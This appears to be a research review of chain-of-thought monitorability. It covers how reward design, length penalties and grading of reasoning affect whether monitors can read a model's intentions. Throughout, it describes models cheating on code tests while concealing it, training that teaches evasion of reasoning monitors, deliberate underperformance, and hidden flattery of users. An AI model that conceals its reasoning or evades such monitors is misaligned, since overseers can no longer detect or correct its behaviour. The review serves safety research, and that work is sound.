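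Monitorability differs from faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in the missing fact can still follow it. A complete account doesn't help a monitor that can't understand it.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

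In 2026, safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting when reinforcement learning will damage monitorability. It splits the reward in two:

total reward = R_output(answer) + R_text(reasoning)

The output reward depends only on the final answer, for example on whether code passes its tests. It pushes the model towards whatever computation produces good answers. The text reward depends only on the words in the reasoning and pushes the model towards certain wording.

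Suppose a coding model can pass its tests only by cheating. Passing earns 1 point, and the model loses 1 point if a monitor finds talk of cheating in its reasoning. Honest code earns 0. Cheating also earns 0 if the reasoning reveals it to the monitor, but earns 1 if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The two rewards are **in conflict** because the model can't earn the full reward if its reasoning describes what it is doing.

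If we replace the penalty with half a point for reasoning in capital letters, the model can write in capitals that it is going to cheat and earn 1.5 points, the same as it would earn by hiding the plan. These rewards are **orthogonal** because the text reward changes the style of the reasoning but doesn't reward leaving anything out.

Rewards are **aligned** if writing text that scores well also helps the model compute better answers. An example is a reward of half a point for a sound derivation in a maths problem. The model has to work through the steps to write the derivation, which makes a correct answer more likely.

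The researchers tested the framework on two tasks: planting a hidden weakness in code and keeping track of coin flips. Before training, they classified each pair of rewards by whether the two conflicted. As predicted, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty counted as conflicting because it led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no hidden reasoning.

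What the model has to compute is easy to specify in both tasks, but much harder to specify for a preference reward on open-ended conversation, where nobody can list the considerations behind a good answer. The class of a reward can also depend on the task. For example, a length penalty conflicts with the output reward only if the task needs more steps than the model can write without a large penalty. The framework also assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and contributes to the answer, which is often untrue for easy questions.

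### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to tell which route the model took.
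- **Outcome-property tests** use a property of the result that researchers can check, such as whether code cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The metric is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so rates of 80 and 90 percent give 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

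Intervention tests need a correction because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the hint. If it gives that answer in 60 percent of runs with the hint and 15 percent without, the hint accounts for (60 − 15)/60, or 75 percent, of the hinted answers in runs with the hint. A monitor that flags 75 percent of those answers therefore gets a corrected true positive rate of 1. If it flags 60 percent of them, its corrected rate is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

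The correction becomes unreliable when the hint has almost no effect. In a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to drop late in one of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs. Guan and colleagues found that the model had almost stopped underperforming by then, so the monitor had little underperformance to detect. They now use 60 percent of the samples to decide whether a hint had an effect, and compute the score from the rest. After about step 600, too few questions qualified under this rule to report a score.

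In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little, though two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scale. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. Preference training could easily encourage models to try to please users.

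To study model size, OpenAI trained a series of models with pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold, using the same reinforcement-learning data for each. A smaller model that reasoned at length could come close to the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of switching to the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

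### Rewards that score only the answer

The results for RLVR only partly match the framework. RLVR usually scores the answer and its format but not what the reasoning says, so under the framework it should not push the model to hide anything.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on different kinds of problems. Both models could already write long reasoning, so the study measures the effect of further training. The table gives changes in g-mean², averaged over the two models. The early gain is the largest rise within the first 300 steps, and the later gain is the change from that peak to step 800.

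| Training problems | Early gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Maths, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Maths, code and science | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because Xiong and colleagues took the best result from the first 300 steps, which random variation alone would make positive. The differences between the rows are more informative, and they favour varied data and instruction-following problems. Training on science lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability slightly on science questions and a lot on code.

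Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Compared with training on the other three subjects alone, it raised the best average score from 0.542 to 0.639 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 in the smaller model. The models given this data trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which may account for some of the gain. Skill at following instructions didn't predict monitorability, so the training itself seems to matter. Xiong and colleagues think strict constraints tie the answer more closely to the reasoning, but their analysis of attention gives little support for this. In more monitorable checkpoints, the reasoning and the answer both attended more to the prompt, while the answer often attended less to the reasoning.

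That pattern is also a reason to be cautious about the metric. A model that attends more to the prompt is more likely to mention a hint in it, which raises g-mean² even if the answer depends no more on the reasoning than before. As a check, the researchers swapped the conclusion of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed with it. The two measures agreed well for Qwen3-4B on most tasks, but less consistently for the smaller model.

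In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct format alone. A judge model checked whether each answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the reasoning generally became less consistent with the answer. The results varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed.

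Zhao and colleagues' result conflicts less with Xiong and colleagues' than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but a model could pass with a false account that ends with the right option, or fail after discussing every influence on its answer. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had also been trained for long reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues' starting model had not. Rewarding only the answer doesn't control the reasoning text, so the text can get better or worse depending on the data and the starting model.

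A flawed answer reward is a more serious problem. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open reasoning models on rewards that contradicted the task. One rewarded exceeding the word limit in the prompt, one rewarded favouring Gemini's responses over equally good ones from Claude, and one rewarded code that passed some tests but not all. The models showed the rewarded behaviour in 87 percent of cases on average, compared with 5 percent for control models trained on the correct rewards. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 percent of these cases, and the average g-mean² was 0.13.

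In the word-limit task, the reasoning mostly discussed staying within the limit, but the response then ran up to three times over it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". No part of the reward applied to the reasoning, so the framework would not have classified the reward as risky. This probably happened because writing too much, or preferring one company's model, requires no working out, so the model can learn the habit without any of it appearing in the written reasoning.

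"Degrades" in the title is a little strong, because the starting models rarely or never misbehaved in these ways and so had no informative reasoning about the misbehaviour to lose. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model new behaviour that its reasoning doesn't reveal. A reward that directly contradicts the prompt is an extreme case, but removing the word limit from the prompt did not solve the problem. The average score was 0.19 without the limit and 0.21 with it.

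### Penalties and limits on length

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a reason to reward short reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty and had a judge model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro. This fits the framework if GPQA-Diamond questions need more reasoning steps, because the penalty then conflicts more with getting the answer right.

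Xiong and colleagues found the opposite when they changed the maximum length of responses during training. The average g-mean² was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. However, a limit only affects responses that reach it, whereas a length penalty always favours a shorter response. Their tests also mostly measured whether the reasoning revealed the use of a hint, which a short text can do while leaving out most of the working.

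### Can models control what their reasoning reveals?

A conflicting reward can hide a model's reasoning only if the model can write text that leaves out what it is doing. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026), OpenAI measured a related ability, controllability, by giving 13 reasoning models ordinary problems along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Depending on the model, between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the reasoning complied. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

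Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but longer reasoning and further post-training reduced it. In a maths version of Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, the score for this control fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI considers this reassuring, since a model that can't avoid a word in its reasoning will probably also struggle to leave out a plan. But maths training gives no reward for following instructions about style, so some of the drop may reflect a general loss of instruction-following.

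The pattern no longer holds for the newest models. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In that card, OpenAI warns that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this warning is based largely on tests that told the model to evade them. Astra also has a new recurrent architecture, so its training rewards may not be the cause.

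In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, so the earlier finding that more post-training reduces it does not always hold. They also found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without writing anything down. From these two abilities, which are imperfect proxies for monitorability, they conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

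### Answers that appear in the activations first

Reasoning can also lag behind what a model has already settled on. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

1. A probe read the activations up to that point. Ordinary linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.
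2. A truncation test showed which answer the model would give at that point.
3. A monitor model read the text so far and reported which answer it had reached, or that it hadn't reached one.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate from the start and the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started low and improved together. The researchers summarised the difference as

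gap = |rise in probe accuracy − rise in monitor accuracy|

averaged over the course of the reasoning. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.40 to 0.95, the gap would be 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

| Model | Gap on MMLU-Redux | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap is large when the model can recall the answer and small when it has to work the answer out, although it stayed substantial for GPT-OSS-120B on the hard questions. The measure compares rates of improvement, so the probe can be ahead of the monitor even when the value is near zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was still somewhat ahead.

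Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues after the model has internally settled on an answer. A model that checks an answer it is already sure of isn't necessarily hiding anything, though the word suggests pretence. Not all of the deliberation is for show. On MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote that it was changing its mind when the probe was less certain. Responses in which the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

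Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap on the same questions, probably because they could answer fewer of them without written reasoning. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether tuning widened the gap. It does show that a probe can detect when a model has settled on an answer early, which a reader of the text would miss.

Difficulty has the opposite effect in hint tests, where Xiong and colleagues found that models were less monitorable on harder questions. A hint lets the model skip working out the answer, and on a question beyond its ability, the model may use the hint without saying so.

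### Why scoring the visible reasoning is riskier

Preference training can score a model's answer alone or its written reasoning as well. Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with them, and a model reasons that the user is wrong but will be happier with agreement. If the raters see only the answer, writing this reasoning doesn't lower the model's score. If they also see the reasoning, they will give it a lower score, so the model scores best by flattering them without writing why. The two rewards conflict because the reward for the answer still favors flattery, while the reward for the reasoning penalizes admitting it. A preference for tidy reasoning would be independent of the reward for the answer and probably harmless.

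Some developers do score the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the answer, but the one for harmlessness scored the reasoning too. MiniMax-M1's developers trained its reasoning heavily against a reward model, and repeatedly had to correct that model's bias towards length. DPO has a similar effect if its answer pairs include the reasoning, which may be one reason Olmo 3 Think concealed hints more often after DPO.

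Rewarding a model for evading a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while avoiding detection by such a monitor. They then picked a checkpoint that often failed hidden tests and concealed this. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of its cheating. Because they chose the checkpoint for its concealment, the result shows what such training can produce but is little evidence of how often it does so.

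Accidents at OpenAI provide some evidence that training can tolerate limited exposure of a model's reasoning to graders. OpenAI discovered that some of its reinforcement learning graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models they scored. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5 percent of the training runs the model produced. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the monitorability score was unaffected.

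Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm is unlikely, but describes a case that the evidence would not reveal. Suppose the model mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1 percent of the affected runs, and the grader lowered its score only in those runs. They would make up 0.0015 percent of all runs, too few to move the average reward or the monitorability score. With enough training, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind.

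Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These accidents are not a good test of deliberate preference training on reasoning, because that training would put pressure on the reasoning in every example, and raters would be reacting to its content.

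Scoring only the answer is safer, but Yan and Hewitt's results show that it isn't enough when the reward is wrong. Training on answers can also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this effect matters more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

Nor is every text reward harmful. Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning for carrying information about the answer. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and answer o, and pair i earns

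r = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three alternatives. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally probable whatever the reasoning, the reward is 0.

On the model trained to evade a monitor, this method raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. On the model trained with a length penalty, it recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. The method also penalises changes in which answers follow from the same reasoning, to discourage the model from inventing a private code. But the reward measures only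 how well the text predicts the answer, so a convincing argument for an answer could score as well as an account of the model's actual reasons for choosing it.
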